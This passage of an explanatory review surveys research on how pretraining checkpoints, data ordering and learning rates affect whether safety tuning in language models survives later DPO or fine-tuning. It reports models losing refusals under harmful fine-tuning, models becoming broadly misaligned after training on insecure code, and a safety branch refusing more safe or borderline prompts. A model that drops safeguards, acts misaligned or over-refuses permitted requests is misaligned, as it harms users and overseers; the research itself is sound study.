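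| OLMo-2, reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Pythia 1B, DPO | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The reinforcement learning tasks had nothing to do with safety. In one, the model earned a reward for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned this about equally well (59.4 and 58.7 percent correct), so a failure to learn the new task does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. The Pythia result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the safety branch there started almost five points lower.

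*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that DPO also made a released model family less safe, raising the rate of unsafe answers in both the assistant and the reasoning versions of the 7B Olmo 3. The finished versions were still far safer than the base model. On one benchmark, unsafe answers fell from 39.0 percent to 3.9 and 7.6 percent. But neither version was as safe as the assistant had been after SFT. The training stages differ in both data and method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO the way the branching experiment does.

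### Where the protection fades, and what it costs

A window of 500 million tokens is about 1 percent of the training before it at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, but a much smaller share later in the run. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from two later checkpoints:

| Training before the window | Window as a share of it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
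| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4.0 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 points |

The first figure is higher than 8.2 because this comparison kept test prompts that overlapped with the safety text. The second figure varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 4.5 points) that the true effect could be zero.

Later checkpoints are also more mature, which could explain the decline, so the researchers returned to the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shortened the window. A window of 5 million tokens had almost no effect, while one of 50 million, about 0.1 percent of the earlier training, had a clear effect. The window's size relative to the earlier training evidently matters, but maturity may matter too, because a window of similar relative size at 504 billion tokens gave an uncertain result.

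If a developer needed the full 1 percent, they would need 40 billion tokens of safety text for the 4-trillion-token OLMo-2 run. Lu and colleagues had 219 million unique tokens and repeated them to fill the window. One pass gave most of the protection, so the repetition wasn't essential, but it is unclear whether anyone could collect enough varied text for a 40-billion-token window.

The safety text seems to have made refusal in general more durable, but not the model's judgement about when to refuse. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts are safe or borderline, the safety branch kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web-text branch, a bigger gap than the average on harmful prompts. A classifier's harmfulness scores for the answers showed at most a weak difference between the branches. In Pythia, though, the two branches refused safe prompts equally often.

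General ability was only slightly lower, averaging 40.2 percent on four benchmarks compared with 41.1 percent for the web-text branch. However, models this weak have little ability to lose on some of these benchmarks. Both scored about 25 percent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing.

It is unknown why the safety text helps. DPO changed the weights by almost the same amount in both branches, and a measurement along the refusal direction didn't cleanly separate the branches.

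### Fine-tuning successive checkpoints

Another way to study readiness is to apply the same tuning to successive checkpoints from one run. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) was an early study that did this, using the first 1B OLMo model. On some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after fine-tuning, up to about step 424,000. Pretraining had made the model easier to fine-tune on these tasks without raising the base model's score.

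Sun and Dredze also found that when they tuned checkpoints on classification tasks, performance on tasks that required writing fell by an average of 61 percent. They tested only general abilities and left preference tuning for later work.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can eventually make the tuned model worse. They tuned checkpoints of the same 1B model on instruction data. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on an instruction-following test and about 2 percent worse on standard benchmarks. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

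Their explanation is that a model becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights as pretraining goes on. They demonstrated this in models with 15 to 90 million parameters by adding random noise to the weights. The same noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. In a simple linear network that learns one feature at a time, strongest first, the effect of learning feature *n* on the loss after adding noise is roughly

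(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

where *d* is the network's width, *γ* the size of the noise and *σₙ* the strength of the feature. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 changes the loss by (0.5 − 2) × 2 = −3, a clear gain. Learning one of strength 0.2 changes it by (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.2 = +0.06. The network would have been better off without the weak feature, because it adds more exposure to noise than it contributes in accuracy.

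### The role of the learning rate

Public checkpoints from different points in a run also differ in learning rate, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this is much of the explanation. They focus on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward around the current weights. A small change does more damage to a sharp model. In the simplest form of training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches

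2 / η

where *η* is the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 therefore raises the ceiling from 2,000 to 20,000.

Checkpoints from two large language models fit this rule, though no one has proved that such models follow it. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, a 3B model, developers held the learning rate steady for most of the run and lowered it at the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat and then rose steeply when the rate fell. From that point, fine-tuning SmolLM3 also damaged its general ability much more. Rofin and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational.

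The learning rate is probably not the full explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in every one of their small models, and the models trained longer were still more sensitive, although a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates.

A checkpoint from the middle of a pretraining run may respond to tuning quite differently from the finished base model, even if the two represent harm in the same way. Rofin and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning preserved more of a model's general ability, so a test of whether a checkpoint is ready for tuning should try several rates. Both groups used Anthropic-HH, a dataset partly about harmlessness, but neither measured whether the tuned models had become safer.

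### Early exposure

Lu and colleagues found that safety text had to come last, but Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining, post-trained the models, and then fine-tuned them on something else. In one version, the post-training data was about music and the final data was about chemistry. They mostly used models with 135 million parameters and checked the main result at 1 billion.

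Models with and without the early exposure predicted music text about equally well after post-training. After the chemistry stage, the models with early exposure had forgotten less.

The researchers then fixed the total amount of music data and varied the share used in pretraining. Saving all of it for post-training gave the best immediate result, but moving some into pretraining improved retention. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, although they also say that retention improved consistently as more data moved into pretraining.

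They explain this with another linear network. If pretraining includes no music, the network never forms features for it, so post-training has to change features that other subjects share. Later training on chemistry then reverses those changes. If pretraining does include music, the network forms separate music features, which chemistry training doesn't alter.

The two findings are compatible. Feng and colleagues scattered the data through pretraining and usually followed it with a full stage on the same data. Lu and colleagues trained on a block of safety text and, in the reversed order, followed it with a block of other data. A developer could mix safety text in throughout and also finish with it, but neither group tested that. Feng and colleagues measured how well models predicted text, so their result may not apply to refusal. The closest evidence on safety comes from Li and colleagues,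 whose models retained safety reflections longer under harmful fine-tuning if they had also learned them in pretraining.

### Whether models revert to pretrained behaviour

Some researchers think safety tuning is fragile because models tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and divide it into two parts. "Resistance" is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. "Rebound" is a tuned model's tendency to return to that behaviour, and to do so faster the further tuning has moved the model from it.

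To test resistance, the researchers saved copies of models at three points in SFT, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Loss was lower in every comparison when the later copy imitated the earlier one, but often only slightly (0.273 against 0.281 in one case on safety data). A later copy has already passed through the earlier stage, so familiarity could explain the difference without any pull towards pretraining.

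To test for rebound, the researchers tuned models on varying amounts of safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models tuned on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety declined faster and they ended up less safe. The researchers repeated this on TinyLlama checkpoints from 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and safety initially declined faster in the later ones. This experiment did measure safety on successive checkpoints, but all three come from the last third of one small model's training.

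Ji and colleagues' theory compares the model to two springs joined end to end. When something pulls on both, the weaker spring stretches more. Here the stiffness of each spring is the size of a dataset, so

pretraining data × shift in pretrained behaviour ≈ tuning data × shift in tuned behaviour

If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as tuning data, further training should shift the tuned behaviour 1,000 times as far as the pretrained behaviour. But the derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, so the order of training doesn't matter. It therefore can't explain the reversed-order result, in which the same amounts of the same text led to average losses of 21 and 36 points.

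Lu and colleagues' result at the late checkpoint also conflicts with Ji and colleagues' finding. After 4 trillion tokens, a web-text window and DPO, the model still refused about 85 percent of harmful prompts on average. That is a loss of at most about 15 points, compared with 32 at the early checkpoint, so more pretraining went with more durable refusal. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues' later training rewarded helpfulness, whereas Ji and colleagues trained directly on unsafe answers.

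Other evidence on reversion is mixed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined Qwen models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. In its examples, these models and their base model gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the aligned assistant gave it a low probability. This looks like a return to earlier behaviour, though a few examples can't rule out that the models had learned something new. The models in *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, did not revert after harmless fine-tuning, which the paper notes is not what Ji and colleagues' experiments would predict.

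A model may retain effects of earlier training even after its behaviour returns to its starting point. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that were trained to write positive film reviews and then trained out of it until their scores matched the base model's. They still gave the original positive reviews a higher probability than the base model did. For models that had 1,024 steps of the first training, the average log probability per token was −2.874, against −3.000 in the base model, or about 13 percent more probability per token. Models with more of the first training also relearned the behaviour faster.

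### What a test of current behaviour can miss

Only two of the groups that tuned several checkpoints or branches measured safety:

| Study | What the researchers tuned | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Dredze | Successive 1B OLMo checkpoints | Not measured | Language tasks and standard benchmarks |
| Springer and colleagues | Successive 1B and 7B checkpoints, and small models | Not measured | Instruction following and standard benchmarks |
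| Rofin and colleagues | Checkpoints of several open models | Not measured | Standard benchmarks |
| Feng and colleagues | Models with and without early exposure | Not measured | Prediction of ordinary text |
| Ji and colleagues | Several finished base models and three TinyLlama checkpoints | Harmfulness of answers | Not the focus |
| Lu and colleagues | Branches from OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints | Refusal of harmful and harmless prompts | Standard benchmarks and instruction following |

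In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the web-text branch refused more often than the safety-text branch after SFT, so a developer choosing by refusal rate at that stage would have picked it, but it refused less often after DPO. A developer could also wrongly reject a base-model checkpoint because its test score stayed flat, even though it had become better at learning from tuning. And a better base model can make a worse assistant, as the 3-trillion-token OLMo checkpoint did.

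The most direct check is to put a copy of each candidate through the planned later training, then test it again on harmful requests, harmless requests and general ability. This takes more work than running a benchmark, but much less than discovering the problem in the finished assistant. It may be possible to predict the result with less work. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well base models could tell good answers from flawed ones, and the scores correlated above 0.9 with performance after post-training. But they were predicting general performance, and a model that recognises a good refusal might still stop refusing after later training.

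Developers who start from someone else's model may not know what text it was trained on last. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers publish this information along with a model's scores.
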